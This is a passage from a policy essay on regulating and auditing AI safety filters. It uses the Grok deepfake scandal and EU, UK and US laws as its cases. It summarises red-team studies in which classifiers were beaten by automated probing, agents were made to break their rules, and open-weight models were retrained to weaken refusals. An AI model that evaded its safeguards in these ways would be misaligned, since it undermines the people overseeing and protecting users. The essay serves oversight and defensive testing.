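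X may find that hard to prove. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. An auditor who accepted X's description of its service would have had no reason to look at Grok. BDO, X's second auditor, gave no conclusion on the main systemic risk duties.

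Britain's Online Safety Act has a gap in its coverage of chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search the web and it cannot produce pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the duties on illegal content apply only to images that users can share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom could therefore investigate images that spread on X, but not illegal images made privately with the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, including whether they had safeguards against such images.

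Ofcom's researchers examined X and Grok on X in February and March 2026 using accounts that Ofcom managed, according to the regulator's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it keeps updating. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* calls this a behavioural audit. Ofcom has not published the results, and the notice does not say whether the researchers tried to evade any safeguards.

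The investigation has led to one fix. In October Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reported that some pornography on X remained visible, under specific conditions, to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. X changed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped the child protection part of the case, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. Users were better protected within weeks or months, but there will be no ruling on whether X had broken the law on child protection.

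By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor Ofcom had announced a finding on Grok. The Commission's list of enforcement actions showed nothing after the case opened, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional notice. Nine reporters had shown within two days of X's announcement that Grok still failed. Regulators will always be slower than reporters because they have to establish facts and hear the company's defence, but a test before launch would not have had to wait for either.

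### What laws on AI models require

The DSA and the Online Safety Act regulate services, while newer laws regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. One of these newer laws explicitly requires adversarial testing.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

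Article 55 refers to testing the model. A separate classifier that checks requests and replies is arguably not part of the model, so a developer could attack the model's trained refusals and leave the classifier untested. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice closes much of this gap for companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter treats input and output filters as safeguards and requires safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure. It also requires evaluators to match the skill and resources of realistic attackers, which amounts to a basic threat model.

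Under the code, independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model as well. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter because few people have the necessary skills. The developer also chooses the evaluators. The code sets no maximum attack success rate.

xAI signed this chapter in July 2025, about five months before the worst of the Grok scandal. That does not prove that xAI broke the code. The four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A developer must look for other systemic risks too, but has much more discretion over them, and sexualised images could easily receive less attention than weapons.

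American state laws focus even more on catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, check whether their safeguards work and use outside assessors. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. Grok's images would not meet this definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

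Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), this is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| Law | Main duty | Who tests | Does it reach the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing of the model | The developer | The trained refusals, but not clearly a separate classifier |
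| EU code of practice | Safeguards that hold up under attack | The developer, normally with outsiders | Yes, for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer | Only as far as the framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer | Only as far as the framework promises |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor | Only if auditors attack it or repeat the developer's tests |

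The DSA's history matters most for the last row. An auditor could check that a developer held the meetings, ran the tests and kept the records that its framework describes without sending a single request to the model. DSA auditors mostly worked this way when the law let them. If Illinois wants its auditors to attack filters, it will probably have to say so in its rules before 2028.

The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools outright, under a rule that took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

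### Recent tests of AI safety filters

Encouragingly, several AI developers, unlike platforms, already pay people to attack their filters and publish the results. Most of these tests concern requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The main examples come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, its successor paper, and the public challenge the company ran between them. Government researchers have produced others. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies et al., 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes automated attacks on classifiers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition that AISI supported.

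| Test | Design | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited testers | Find one method that gets full answers to ten forbidden questions | 183 people, an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Nobody succeeded |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Get answers to eight forbidden questions | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people answered all eight, one of them with a single method |
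| Anthropic, later classifiers | Experts attack the cheaper, layered version | 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious weakness, but no method that worked for everything |
| Davies and colleagues | Automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers | Computer time and a very large number of blocked requests | Got past both |
| Zou and colleagues | Make 22 AI agents break their own rules | 1.8 million attempts | More than 60,000 successes |

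The first two rows cover different versions of Anthropic's filter, so they don show one filter getting worse. Nobody beat the first version, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The public attacked a later version that customers could use. The questions and testers also differed. A company that published only the first result would have given a misleading picture of its product.

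Hours of effort are also a less reliable measure than they seem. Anthropic's classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks when Davies and colleagues beat them with software that started without any human examples. The software triggered the filter many times before it succeeded, so a company that watches for accounts with an unusual number of blocked requests could have stopped it. Testers should therefore report how many blocked requests they needed as well as whether they succeeded.

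In Zou and colleagues' competition, only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but there were so many attempts that every agent eventually broke its rules. AISI similarly reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a broadly effective way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this was taking longer on some newer systems. No developer can honestly promise a filter that never fails, and a law that demanded one would be broken or ignored.

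The most informative tests gave outsiders more access than an ordinary user account provides. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, versions of a model with and without its safeguards, along with the classifiers' scores. Testers could compare the versions to work out what the filter contributed. One weakness was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the system rather than patching it. The same month, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made changes in response.

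These are good examples of testing and repair, but they come from the companies' own accounts. AISI tests by agreement, so a developer can decline, delay or restrict access. The companies that cooperate most are probably not the ones whose filters most need testing. No government has published a comparable programme of attacks on image generators' safeguards against sexual deepfakes, the area where Grok failed.

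### Proposals for graded audits

Several researchers want to turn this voluntary testing into a formal audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is a continuous audit strict enough to detect a developer trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

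For a filter, the lowest level of audit might mean a few weeks of attacks on a test copy, plus interviews and a review of the developer's earlier tests. At the highest level, auditors might need their own technical way to confirm that the copy they attacked matches the live system and that nobody loosened the threshold after the audit. The higher levels would cost far more, and some of the technology for checking such claims without exposing secrets does not exist yet.

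*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) describes a more modest approach, in which a reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. It sets out "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" ways to do this. Such reviews would suit the laws in California and New York, which already require companies to have frameworks. But a company whose framework promised little could easily comply.

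Grading audits by thoroughness would fix a weakness in DSA audits. A DSA auditor gives its conclusion with reasonable assurance even if it only read about a filter and never attacked it, so readers can't tell from the conclusion how thorough the audit was. Readers could learn this from a stated level, but not whether the filter is any good, because an auditor can examine a poor filter thoroughly. Companies would be tempted to advertise the level as a grade for their product, so the published result should give the attack success rate and the share of lawful requests blocked alongside the level.

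### Where the platform precedent holds

The first problem that carries over from platform audits is that the audited company sets its own benchmarks. X decided that Grok did not belong in its risk reports, and an AI developer writing a safety framework has just as much freedom. It could promise to resist "common" attacks, test only those and pass its audit every year.

A regulator can reject such a benchmark, as the European Commission did in a case about scam advertisements. On 3 December, it objected in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had not sufficiently assessed specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and said that Meta should base its risk assessments on the best available evidence about those tactics. Meta can still contest these preliminary findings. If they stand, they will be the clearest statement so far that a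 company has to study how people evade its defences. The same Article 34 will apply to ChatGPT. But according to the Commission, the risk had remained largely unchanged through four yearly risk reports, so a duty to assess it had not been enough to make Meta fix it.

The next difficulty is that if AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as platforms do, a critical auditor can lose the client. The danger may be greater in AI, which has only a handful of large developers, because a small audit firm could depend on one of them for most of its income. Brundage and colleagues recognise this conflict and want safeguards against it. Government testers avoid it, but they need a right to test. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access through an interface or to the source code. This is a stronger basis for an outside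 adversarial test than anything in the American state laws.

Both kinds of filter also change between yearly audits. The EU code asks signatories to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is better than once a year, but the products still change faster. Short, unannounced checks would help fill the gaps. Ofcom has planned similar checks since summer 2026 to see how platforms handle illegal content, in some cases using accounts that a platform cannot trace to the regulator. It also planned to query generative AI models through developer interfaces to see whether they produce content harmful to children.

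Platform oversight is a weaker precedent for auditing adversarial tests, because the platforms had published none and their auditors had few to examine. An AI developer that follows the EU code will have its tests on file. An auditor could pick some at random, repeat them on the live product and check whether the results match. The auditor would also need to ask for the tests the developer chose not to publish, since a company that ran 20 and reported only the best three could describe those three truthfully and still give a misleading picture.

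### Where AI filters differ

A tester can question a chatbot in private, without exposing users to a scam or a threat, and can see at once whether the model answered. On the invented social network, 7,600 attempts took one person about 380 hours. Software sending one request a second to a chatbot would finish in just over two hours, although somebody would still have to judge the replies. This makes frequent independent tests much easier to run on chatbots than on platforms, but people trying to evade the filters can test them just as easily.

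But private testing cannot replace the company's records. It shows how a filter responds to requests the testers thought of, while only the provider knows what its users ask for and how often they get it. Auditors still need samples of real conversations to measure how common misuse is, and those conversations are often more personal than social network posts. Few users would expect an accounting firm to read what they told a chatbot about their health. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by reading the conversations on the company's premises with names removed, or by running their own classifier over the logs and reading only a small sample.

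The second difference is how much harm a single failure can do. One complete and correct answer about a biological weapon could matter more than millions of insults. Suppose evaders make a million attempts a year to get such an answer. To keep the chance of even one success below 5%, the filter would have to fail on fewer than about one attempt in 20 million. To show with 95% confidence that the filter met that standard, testers would need nearly 60 million random attempts without a failure, and the result still wouldn't apply to evaders who adapt.

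For the gravest risks, testing can prove that a filter is inadequate but not that it is adequate, so an auditor also has to look at other defences, such as how quickly the company notices a persistent attacker and whether the model contains enough knowledge to be dangerous. Sexual deepfakes fall between insults and weapons. Every image can seriously harm the person in it, but a regulator still mainly needs to know whether the filter lets through a few images or thousands an hour, which an attack success rate measures reasonably well.

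Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the provider's filter and train it further to weaken its refusals. An audit of that filter therefore covers only the provider's own service. A more useful test is to attack the model as a malicious user would after downloading it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk.

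That approach helps only before release. Afterwards, the law can still apply to a business that runs an open-weight model as a public service, because the business chooses which filters to install and a tester can attack them like any others. The difficulty is finding the business and making it comply.

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. The links varied widely in seriousness. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 had their names on pages that advertised tools for making such images. Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU, which the DSA's strictest duties do not cover.

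Their search can't establish that on its own, because they looked only at sites already known for this kind of material. Grok's output in January suggests that a large platform can produce enormous numbers of such images when its safeguards fail. But they also recommend extending the EU's ban to the misuse of open-weight models, a problem that no filter audit can solve. They also want duties for the app stores, payment firms and web hosts that these sites depend on. A regulator can find those companies more easily than the people who run the sites.
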